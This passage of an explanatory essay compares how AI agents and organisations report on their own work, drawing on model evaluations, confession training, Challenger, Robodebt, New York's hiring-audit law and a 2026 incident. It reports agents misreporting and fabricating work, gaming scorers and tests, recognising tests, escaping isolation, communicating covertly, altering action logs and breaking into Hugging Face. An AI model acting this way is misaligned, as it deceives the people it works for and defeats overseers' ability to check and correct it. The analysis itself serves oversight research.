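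Lemkin's other complaints are harder to explain as ignorance. He said the agent had hidden bugs by making up data and reports, and had lied about a test of the software. It also created a database of 4,000 people who didn't exist. An agent that has run a test has access to the result, so if it misreports the result, its training is a better explanation. Developers who reward a coding model when its work appears to succeed will sometimes reward work that only appears to succeed, along with the model's message saying that it did. Halstead and Westover make a similar argument about o3-mini's false assurances.

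To deceive in the strict sense, a model must have the information that its statement is false and make the statement anyway. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* mentions experiments in which models expressed an intention to lie in their chain of thought and then lied, but it calls this rare. AI Digest more often finds agents making self-serving false statements that people would object to from a human, whether or not they were deliberate. The o3-mini example comes closest to strict deception, but the evidence for it is a summary of the model's reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the answer.

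The office can use the log to correct a false statement about payslips without knowing its cause, but knowing the cause helps predict when the agent will misreport again. An agent that confabulates is most likely to misreport when it lacks information, while one that has learned to make its work look successful is most likely to do so after the work has failed, when the office most needs a true report.

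### How often newer models misreport their work

Developers now test for false work reports before they release a model. In one of OpenAI's tests, a coding model fails if its final message misrepresents what it did, including by falsely reporting completed actions, access to tools, checks on the work or work still running in the background. In another test, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable and checks whether the model discloses this in its final message.

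To test for omissions, Anthropic gives a model the record of a coding session and asks it to summarize the work. The session contains failures that a user would probably miss, such as a feature that doesn't exist. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, looked for false data labels in a simulated research task. OpenAI published Apollo's findings in the GPT-6 Astra system card.

| Who measured it | What counted as a failure | Result |
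|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misrepresenting coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol failed 4 times as often as GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI | Not admitting that search was unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol failed 10 times as often as GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Leaving failures out of a summary | Claude Opus 4.8: 3.7%; Claude Mythos Preview: 27.6% |
| Apollo Research | Entering false data labels | GPT-6 Astra: 0.17%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 36% |

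OpenAI made its comparisons at the highest reasoning effort. It later ran slightly updated versions of both tests on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work nearly 8 times as often as GPT-6 Sol and failed to mention the missing search tool nearly 16 times as often.

These are large improvements, but none of the tests predicts how often an agent will misreport ordinary work. OpenAI chose coding tasks that were likely to elicit dishonesty, and left out the standing instructions that its own products give models to prevent it. An office that builds its own agent would also lack such instructions unless it wrote its own.

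Anthropic's test measures only whether a model reports bad news that it can see. The model summarises a session that was written in advance, so it has done none of the work and doesn't need to introspect, because all the evidence is in the text it reads. The test is still useful to the benefits office, because the agent there could also see how many payslips it had opened.

*Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, finds a considerable improvement in honesty, especially in agents' reports of their work. But the model also became somewhat worse at resisting instructions hidden in material it reads, which thezvi attributes to Anthropic removing some training to avoid dishonesty. Dishonesty persisted in later models. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

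Apollo's result is the hardest to explain as ignorance. Astra entered false labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In some follow-up conversations, it repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction. When the prompt included an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra entered no false labels in 20,000 runs.

Apollo doesn't treat the low rate as substantial evidence about the model either way, because it had only three days for testing and Astra often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Its reasoning included statements to that effect in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

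OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks is closer to ordinary work. Its monitor flagged low-severity faults in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Typical low-severity faults are overstating confidence and claiming too much success, but the figures include other faults. As with the more serious flags, the monitor may have missed more of Astra's faults than of Sol's.

### Rewarding a separate confession

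All these tests depend on somebody checking the model's account. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to volunteer what a checker would find. The model writes a second report, which is rewarded separately.

The model first does its task as usual, and a scoring procedure rates the answer for correctness, style, safety and other qualities. The model then receives a request for a confession, a report that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, and whether the answer followed each one. The confession also lists any uncertainties or ambiguities the model encountered. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, based on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and the uncertainties are covered. Training applies this score only to the confession, so an admission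 can't lower the score for the task. Aviation safety schemes use a similar separation when they protect pilots who report their own mistakes.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked a model for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its chain of thought that its counts might not be exact. It then labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" anyway, which could persuade a careless grader that it had followed the instruction. In its confession, it reported that it had failed and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

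The benefits agent's incentives would change in the same way. Suppose its instructions require it to read every payslip, and it opens only two. If a single score covers everything it writes, admitting this makes its work look worse, so training favours silence. With a separate score, the agent gains nothing on the task by staying silent. What matters is how the judge treats the confession:

gain from admitting = chance that the judge rewards a true admission − chance that it rewards a false denial

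If the judge rewards 90% of true admissions and 30% of false denials, the gain from admitting is 0.6, so training favours admission. If the judge can't tell them apart and rewards 80% of each, the gain is zero.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions, invented facts and similar faults. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, it doesn't show how often the model confessed when it broke an instruction. The figure would be the same if the model broke instructions in 44% of cases and failed to confess a tenth of the violations, or broke them in 8.8% and failed to confess half.

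OpenAI says almost all the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This limits what the method can reveal, because a model can't confess to something it doesn't recognise as a violation. The benefits agent could confess that it had opened only two payslips, but it probably couldn't confess that the caseworker's old note had made it harsher unless it had detected the influence and recognised it as improper.

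### Learning to look honest

The judge in this training has no independent record of whether the model complied. OpenAI explains that if developers already knew about a violation, they could penalise it directly and wouldn't need a confession. So the training rewards accounts that convince the judge, and a model might learn to sound honest without being honest.

OpenAI argues that a true account, backed by evidence, is usually easier to produce than an invented one coherent enough to pass. It tested its confession method by using a weak judge, which the model could fool, to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, and their scores rose while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases in which it hadn't complied.

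This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, since the model could have fooled the judge twice and didn't. But the experiment needed a stronger evaluator to recognise the violations, and OpenAI's argument is weakest where no evaluator can check the account. A false denial is risky when a judge can count the words in a sentence or look for a third payslip in the log. But a judge can't tell from the text whether a note influenced a decision, and an invented account of that influence may be as easy to produce as a true one.

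A model could also learn to confess to violations it did not commit if the judge tends to reward self-criticism. The Replit agent is not reported to have had this training, but its contrite report wrongly said that it had destroyed every version of the database. OpenAI counts false admissions as a separate kind of error. It says that errors in confessions are typically benign and come from honest confusion. It presents the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and training data.

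Many confessions don't need privileged access either, because the model can reread its answer, as another model could. OpenAI found that confessions stayed effective when the model had answered without any written reasoning, so they don't depend on rereading a chain of thought. But the model can still reread the answer, which is enough to reveal a miscounted sentence. Only the outsider test, in which a second model reads the same text, could show that a confession draws on anything beyond that text.

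There are simpler ways to get more honest reports. Anthropic compared methods for improving honesty in models that generate statements they believe to be false. The best were further training on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts that encourage honesty. The benefits office could try such a prompt without retraining its agent. It could also ask the agent to list any skipped steps before each letter goes out, then compare the list with the log. The office would still need to check an empty list, because an agent that never noticed the third payslip would also report no skipped steps.

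## Do organisations report accurately on how they decide?

When the benefits office answered the appeal, it wrote that a member of staff checks every refusal. Whoever drafted that sentence may never have checked a refusal. She may have copied it from a procedure manual, and a manager may have approved it without asking the caseworkers. Somebody has to assemble an organisation's account of how it decides from records and from people who each saw part of the work. Some of those people will lose money or standing if the account is unflattering.

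An organisation's account of a decision is in one respect easier to check than a model's, because staff leave emails, drafts and minutes. A court or public inquiry can demand these records and question the people who wrote them. Investigators can therefore find ground truth that researchers studying models usually have to create by experiment.

### Procedures on paper

*Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, explains why an organisation's formal procedures may have little to do with how its staff work. An organisation needs other people's approval to get money, licences and customers, and it gains approval by adopting the procedures that its society considers proper. But these procedures often slow the work down or conflict with one another, so managers may keep them on paper while staff work in some other way. Meyer and Rowan called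 this decoupling, and thought that organisations protect it by inspecting their own work lightly and assuming that everyone acts in good faith.

Argyris and Schön's distinction between the theories people profess and the ones they act on describes a similar gap, and decoupling helps explain why it lasts. If outsiders ask only whether the benefits office has a checking procedure, the office gets full credit for having one. At 1,000 refusals a month, a twenty-minute check of each takes 333 hours of staff time and a ten-second glance takes fewer than three, but the office tells claimants the same thing in either case.

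Decoupling isn't inevitable. In a 2010 study, the sociologist Tim Hallett described a primary school where a new principal made teachers follow accountability rules that had been mostly ceremonial. The change caused turmoil among the teachers.

### The odds of losing a shuttle

An organisation can also give a false account because its leaders believe it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he noted that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch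 a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance, it was about one in a million.

Feynman considered two explanations for management's figure. Managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, or they may have believed the figure. If they did believe it, he wrote, that would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers (quoted in The Laboratorium, a blog, 2003).

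The O-rings suggest how managers could have come to believe it. Gas had eroded the rings on earlier flights without causing a disaster. In one case it had burned a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The builders designed the beam not to crack at all, so the crack shows it had no safety factor. Motherboard, a technology magazine, quotes his view that officials had "fooled themselves" about the erosion.

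The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the fullest account of how this happened in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Each time engineers and managers found damage, they analysed it through the official procedure, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their decision. That decision became the baseline for the next flight, so slightly worse damage looked only slightly unusual. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Feynman had already noticed that the criteria in NASA's flight reviews often became gradually less strict.

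What an overseer should do depends on which explanation is right. Penalties might deter managers who exaggerate for money. But if Vaughan is right, most of the people involved followed the rules and believed what they signed, so an investigator looking for liars or missing paperwork would have found little wrong before the accident.

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers withdrew the advice after NASA officials challenged it. A presidential commission later found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the original advice. If someone had asked them that morning whether the contractor had objected to the cold, they would have honestly but wrongly said no.

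### A reason adopted after the decision

In 2018, the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a question about citizenship to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and non-governmental organisations sued, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

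Internal documents that emerged in the lawsuit showed a different order of events, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) recounts in the Court's words. Ross had wanted the question since he took office and told his staff to make it happen. They looked into whether another agency would request the data. Ross himself then asked the Attorney General whether the Justice Department would do so, and adopted the voting rights reason late in the process. The Court concluded that this reason, the only one he had given, "seems to have been contrived".

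This explanation is post hoc. Ross adopted the reason after making up his mind, so it can't have caused his decision. To show this, the investigators needed only dated documents, which he had not published with it.

SCOTUSblog, which covers the Court, reports that the justices found no breach of the Census Act or the constitutional clause on counting the population. They voted five to four to send the decision back because the evidence didn't match Ross's explanation. Ross might therefore have been allowed to ask the question if he had given his real reason. According to The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must give genuine reasons if court review is to be more than "an empty ritual". The government dropped the question the following month.

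The Court's standard is low, though. It contrasted the case with the typical one, in which an agency may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones (quoted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'*, 2019). An agency that gave one real reason and kept quiet about another would probably pass. Justice Thomas objected even to this standard, writing in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

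### What Robodebt officials told the Ombudsman

Ross's explanation failed because a court could obtain his department's documents. In Australia, officials gave a false account of a welfare scheme to the independent body investigating it, and the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

The scheme, now known as Robodebt, began in 2015. The Department of Human Services (DHS) used it to reclaim benefits from people who had supposedly hidden earnings. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme averaged their yearly income, taken from tax office records, over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat her as having hidden that amount in every fortnight she claimed.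 If she couldn't disprove it, DHS would demand money back. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

A public inquiry, the Royal Commission, reported in 2023. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. DHS's analysis that year found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated manually. When DSS objected again in January 2015, DHS removed the references to averaging from the draft brief for the minister but kept averaging in the plan.

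The Royal Commission found that officials then gave misleading accounts to several audiences.

| Audience | What officials told them | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee, March 2015 | The proposal would not change how DHS assessed income | DHS planned to use averaging and had left it out of the description |
| DHS staff, January 2017 | DHS had not changed how it assessed income | DHS had seldom used averaging before, but now did so on a large scale |
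| Ombudsman, early 2017 | The 2014 legal advice concerned a different proposal, which DHS had since revised | The lawyer's instructions described essentially the scheme that DHS introduced |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an investigation in January 2017 after public criticism of the scheme. DSS officials met the Ombudsman's staff that month and didn't mention the 2014 advice. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's later investigation of six people, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that DSS eventually sent the 2014 advice combined with new advice from 2017. The Royal Commission said the 2017 advice was incorrect and that a lawyer had written it under pressure. It also found that DSS held back the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that DSS's explanation was false.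 The National Anti-Corruption Commission also concluded that a deputy secretary had intentionally omitted the 2014 advice from the reply to the Ombudsman's first request.

DHS officials influenced the Ombudsman's report too. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) describes evidence that senior officials "effectively co-wrote" it, and that one of them readily admitted trying to influence the Ombudsman. The report, published in April 2017, found the scheme consistent with legislation and policy, although Lawyers Weekly notes that it didn't mention whether averaging was lawful. A minister then used the report to defend the scheme, so the public received the departments' account of themselves under an independent body's name.

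The Royal Commission, quoted in The Canberra Times, thought neither department had satisfactorily answered whether averaging was legal. The Ombudsman should therefore have considered asking the government's own solicitor, or at least formally recommended that DHS get outside advice.

Comparing the expected caseload with staffing levels would have exposed another false assurance, that staff would mostly assess cases by hand. According to Information Age, officials expected the scheme to produce 867,000 interventions over three years, or 289,000 a year. DHS had enough staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year. Anyone with the figures could test the benefits office's claim about checking every refusal in a similar way, by dividing the hours staff spent on refusals by the number of refusals to get the average time available for each check.

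Investigators have found it much harder to establish what individuals knew than to show that the statements were false. The Royal Commission made findings against the six people it referred, including that two senior DSS officials had knowingly misled the Ombudsman. After hearing evidence from more than 40 witnesses, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that only one of those two had engaged in corrupt conduct, along with a DHS official who had misled DSS in 2015. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct and referred nobody for prosecution. A separate public service inquiry, reported in The Nightly's *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code*, found that the head of DHS had breached the code of conduct 12 times. It did not find that she had misled the cabinet, although the Royal Commission had.

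Some relevant information never reached the head of DHS in writing. About 60% of the people in a 2015 pilot hadn't responded to the department, far more than DHS had assumed. Staff drafted a brief for her on the pilot, but a manager stopped it. The Royal Commission thought either that she had preferred to hear the results orally or that staff were afraid to give her bad news. DHS also hired the consultancy PwC to review parts of the scheme, but never took delivery of its critical report.

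Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make such gaps harder to create. For example, departments would have to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they hadn't, and the Ombudsman would keep a log of communications with any department under investigation.

### Audits that employers publish themselves

New York City tried to make employers reveal how they use hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools for employment decisions must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Enforcement began in July 2023.

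In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance with New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found that 18 (4.6%) had published audits and 13 (3.3%) had published notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. When an employer has published nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

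The city agency responsible for enforcement had the same difficulty. RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that a State Comptroller audit in December 2025 found 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies where the agency had found one. Potential cases aren't proven violations, but the gap is wide enough to make the agency's figure a poor guide to how many employers comply. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints. The Comptroller's statement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Candidates then often don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

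Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors later noted that the city also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That may reflect better reporting, but the city could equally be using more tools, and it can't tell from the list how many are missing.

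### A tidy account of an algorithm

Even an employer that publishes an audit may reveal little about its own decisions. The main figure in these audits compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = (share of a group selected) ÷ (share selected in the group with the highest rate)

Suppose an employer's tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.5 for women. City rules allow an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. If the tool selected 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women at the other employers, the combined selection rates are 40% for men and 38% for women, and the ratio rises to 0.95. Every number in the audit is correct, but a woman applying to the first employer would overestimate her chances.

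Explanations of an algorithm can mislead in a similar way. Aïvodji and colleagues studied this in a 2019 paper, *Fairwashing*, whose title means making an unfair algorithm look fair. Organisations often explain a complicated algorithm with a short list of rules that gives mostly the same decisions. The usual measure of such a list is its fidelity:

fidelity = (decisions where the rules and the algorithm agree) ÷ (all decisions)

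Several lists of rules may have similar fidelity, so an organisation can choose one that looks fair. Aïvodji and colleagues automated this search and found fair-looking lists for algorithms that predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Suppose the benefits office publishes the rule "refuse if income is above the limit", and it matches 950 of the agent's 1,000 decisions, a fidelity of 95%. The other 50 decisions might all be refusals of claimants with low incomes and an old note from a caseworker, and the published rule would hide those refusals.

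An organisation could also deceive the software that outsiders use to explain algorithms. Many of these tools repeatedly change details of a case and record how the output changes. The altered cases often look unlike real ones, so a program can recognise them and treat them fairly while discriminating in real cases. Slack and colleagues showed this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), named after two popular tools. In their experiments, programs that decided real cases by race could make the tools attribute the decisions to irrelevant details. GPT-6 Astra's apparent awareness that it was being tested raises a similar concern, although the programs in this study were designed to detect the test.

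An explanation can mislead unintentionally if an analyst chooses the neatest list of rules without checking whom it fails to describe. Outsiders can discover this by comparing the explanation with real decisions they select themselves. In the benefits office, they would look at the 50 decisions the rule got wrong and find the notes. This requires access to the decisions, which the summary an employer posts under Local Law 144 doesn't provide.

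### Reports that pilots volunteer

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System shows that people will report their own mistakes if the terms are right. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

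The Federal Aviation Administration started a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confide in an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the collection of reports. Its analysts read each report and may phone the author for details. They then remove names and other identifying information before adding the report to a public database. They return the part of the form with the author's name as proof of filing.

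The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, she sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it, and the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

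Under these terms, a pilot gains protection by filing a report, even if it makes her look bad. By contrast, a DHS compliance officer who saw that Robodebt's process was missing information had to take her concerns to the managers running the scheme. She raised them with her supervisor and then her directors in 2016, and emailed the head of the department in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that the head of the department failed to engage with her concerns.

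The aviation reports have well-known biases. Reporting is voluntary, so an increase may mean that pilots made more mistakes or that more of them wrote in. Pilots benefit most from the protection when the FAA would probably have found out anyway, which encourages them to report errors that show up on radar. NASA doesn't verify most reports, and warns that the database can't show how common a problem is. At best, the number of separate incidents reported is a minimum for how many occurred. The scheme protects individuals, but offers no comparable protection to an airline that admits its managers ignored a warning.

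Pilots are probably more reliable about what happened than about why. A pilot who writes that she descended too early because she was tired can remember the descent, and flight data can often confirm it. But tiredness is a reason anyone would expect a pilot to give, and she may be no more able than the shoppers in the stocking experiment to tell whether it was the cause.

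## Do AI developers' reports on themselves match what outsiders find?

AI developers report on themselves in system cards, incident reports and risk reports, which are published arguments about how much risk a developer's models and practices pose. Any of these reports can be wrong even if everyone who worked on it was honest, because a developer may not know what its systems did or what its training taught them. Since late 2025, some developers have let outsiders check parts of their accounts, and after a serious incident in 2026 those outsiders had a lot to check.

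### How long OpenAI took to find out

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit security flaws. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got online, worked together and broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI noticed or did |
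|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left notes for one another on a shared server, and some reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the server | After an alert, staff traced the activity to a security test but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server failed under the agents' activity | After a second alert, OpenAI took it offline; security tests resumed on 7 July |
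| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained further access inside OpenAI | An alert led OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face |

OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July that its agents were involved in the attack. It had made the connection nine days after the agents first broke in and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

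Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. An internal team noticed the agents' message board about eight weeks before OpenAI made the connection, and the staff who handled the June alert also identified a message board. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July, the board's existence and the significance of the messages "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents. If someone had asked those leaders on 7 July whether the agents were communicating, they might have honestly but wrongly said no, like the officials who approved the Challenger launch.

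These admissions are evidence of OpenAI's candour. Outsiders had little chance of discovering the warnings from May and June, so a developer that published only flattering facts would have left them out. The announcement of 21 July is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server and the connection might have come out anyway.

A candid report can still be incomplete. In October, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still reviewing what its agents had done in recent months and notifying the organisations they had affected. Other developers have had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has disclosed cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and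 that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### Two accounts of what the agents wanted

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

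The two reports give different motives. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

To pass a task, an agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data. Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used that way. Within hours, the agents found another way to produce the data for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail them for using the wrong route. They hoped that other runs of the test, stored at Hugging Face, would show how the scorer did this. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had.

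METR's explanation fits those agents better, because a stolen solution would have been little use to an agent that already had the data and was confident its task was impossible. OpenAI's explanation may fit other agents, since OpenAI reports that on 8 July, before the attack, agents were asking one another for public material about the tests. The motive may also have changed over the following days. METR says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the scorer.

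A developer can hide the answers better if agents are looking for them, but if agents are trying to find out how their work is judged, the developer also has to protect the scorer and the records it reads.

The benefits office's log of opened files is one such record, but a log is good ground truth only if the agent can't write to it. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record of an action differ from what they had done. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. These two statements are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI was referring to different logs or didn't count the tests. Both organisations think the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

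METR describes at length the weaknesses in its own conclusions about motive. The evidence comes largely from chains of thought, which may leave out what drove an agent. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by about 5% of the agents in the attack. These AI analysts often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies by the analysts, but isn't confident that it would have detected them.

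OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and METR agreed to answer seven questions about the agents. The events of May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response were out of scope. METR therefore did not check most of the dates that show how slowly OpenAI reacted, and OpenAI's account is the only source for them. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

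OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. It also praises OpenAI for inviting the team back twice and supplying much more data than it had at first. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It admits that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

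A commenter on the LessWrong forum post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

### What the training had rewarded

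OpenAI also learned from the incident that its training had taught the models unintended behavior. It searched the chains of thought, actions and outputs from millions of past training and test runs, and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and earned a reward, so the training reinforced the cheating. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time from there and also earned a reward.

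Some training tasks were accidentally impossible. In May, for example, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open. OpenAI found that agents had learned during training to look for tools they weren't supposed to use, especially when the ones they expected were missing or broken. They had also learned to leave one another messages. In one training run, the share of runs with unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. The research model that drove the attack had trained during the weeks when the message board was available.

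In Argyris and Schön's terms, OpenAI's espoused theory was that its training rewarded models for doing tasks as intended, but in its theory-in-use, training sometimes rewarded them for getting round the task. The two could differ without anyone at OpenAI lying. Its chain-of-thought monitoring had previously focused on models that staff used for coding, rather than on training and tests, so OpenAI had not been looking where the evidence was. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

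OpenAI may have misjudged its test as well. According to METR, the people who built the test estimate that 30% to 40% of its 898 tasks, or at least 269, can't be solved in the intended way. But OpenAI found only 198 tasks that no model had ever answered correctly. If both figures are right, models got credit for at least 70 tasks that couldn't be solved as intended. That is plausible because OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had found its answer. The test would then have overstated how well the models could do what it was supposed to measure.

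No outsider has confirmed OpenAI's account of its training, since METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. The account also depends on the agents having written freely about their cheating, which is more likely if training never penalised them for what they wrote. Suppose training deducts points whenever the benefits agent writes in its chain of thought that it will claim to have read a payslip it couldn't open. The agent may stop making false claims, or it may just stop writing about them. In the second case, a later search of its reasoning would make the agent look much more honest than it is.

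OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep the chain of thought out of scoring for this reason, but neither has fully succeeded. OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that its training had unintentionally exposed some chains of thought to grading, and Anthropic made a similar disclosure in its August 2026 risk report. Before discovering this, either company could have sincerely assured an outsider that its training had not graded its models' reasoning. Like the missed alerts, these disclosures count in the developers' favour, because an outsider without access to the training system could hardly have found the error. They also show that a developer's assurance about its training is only as reliable as its checks on its training software.

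### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report contains an argument as well as facts, and outsiders can test whether the facts support the argument. In its first such report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its general claims about Opus 4 were that the model was unreliable on very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

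METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the full report without redactions, an internal team's critique of it and sample data from tests of the model, all provided by Anthropic. METR also interviewed key employees, and asked whether any of them had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of questions, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement of them. METR considered the redactions in the public version small and justified.

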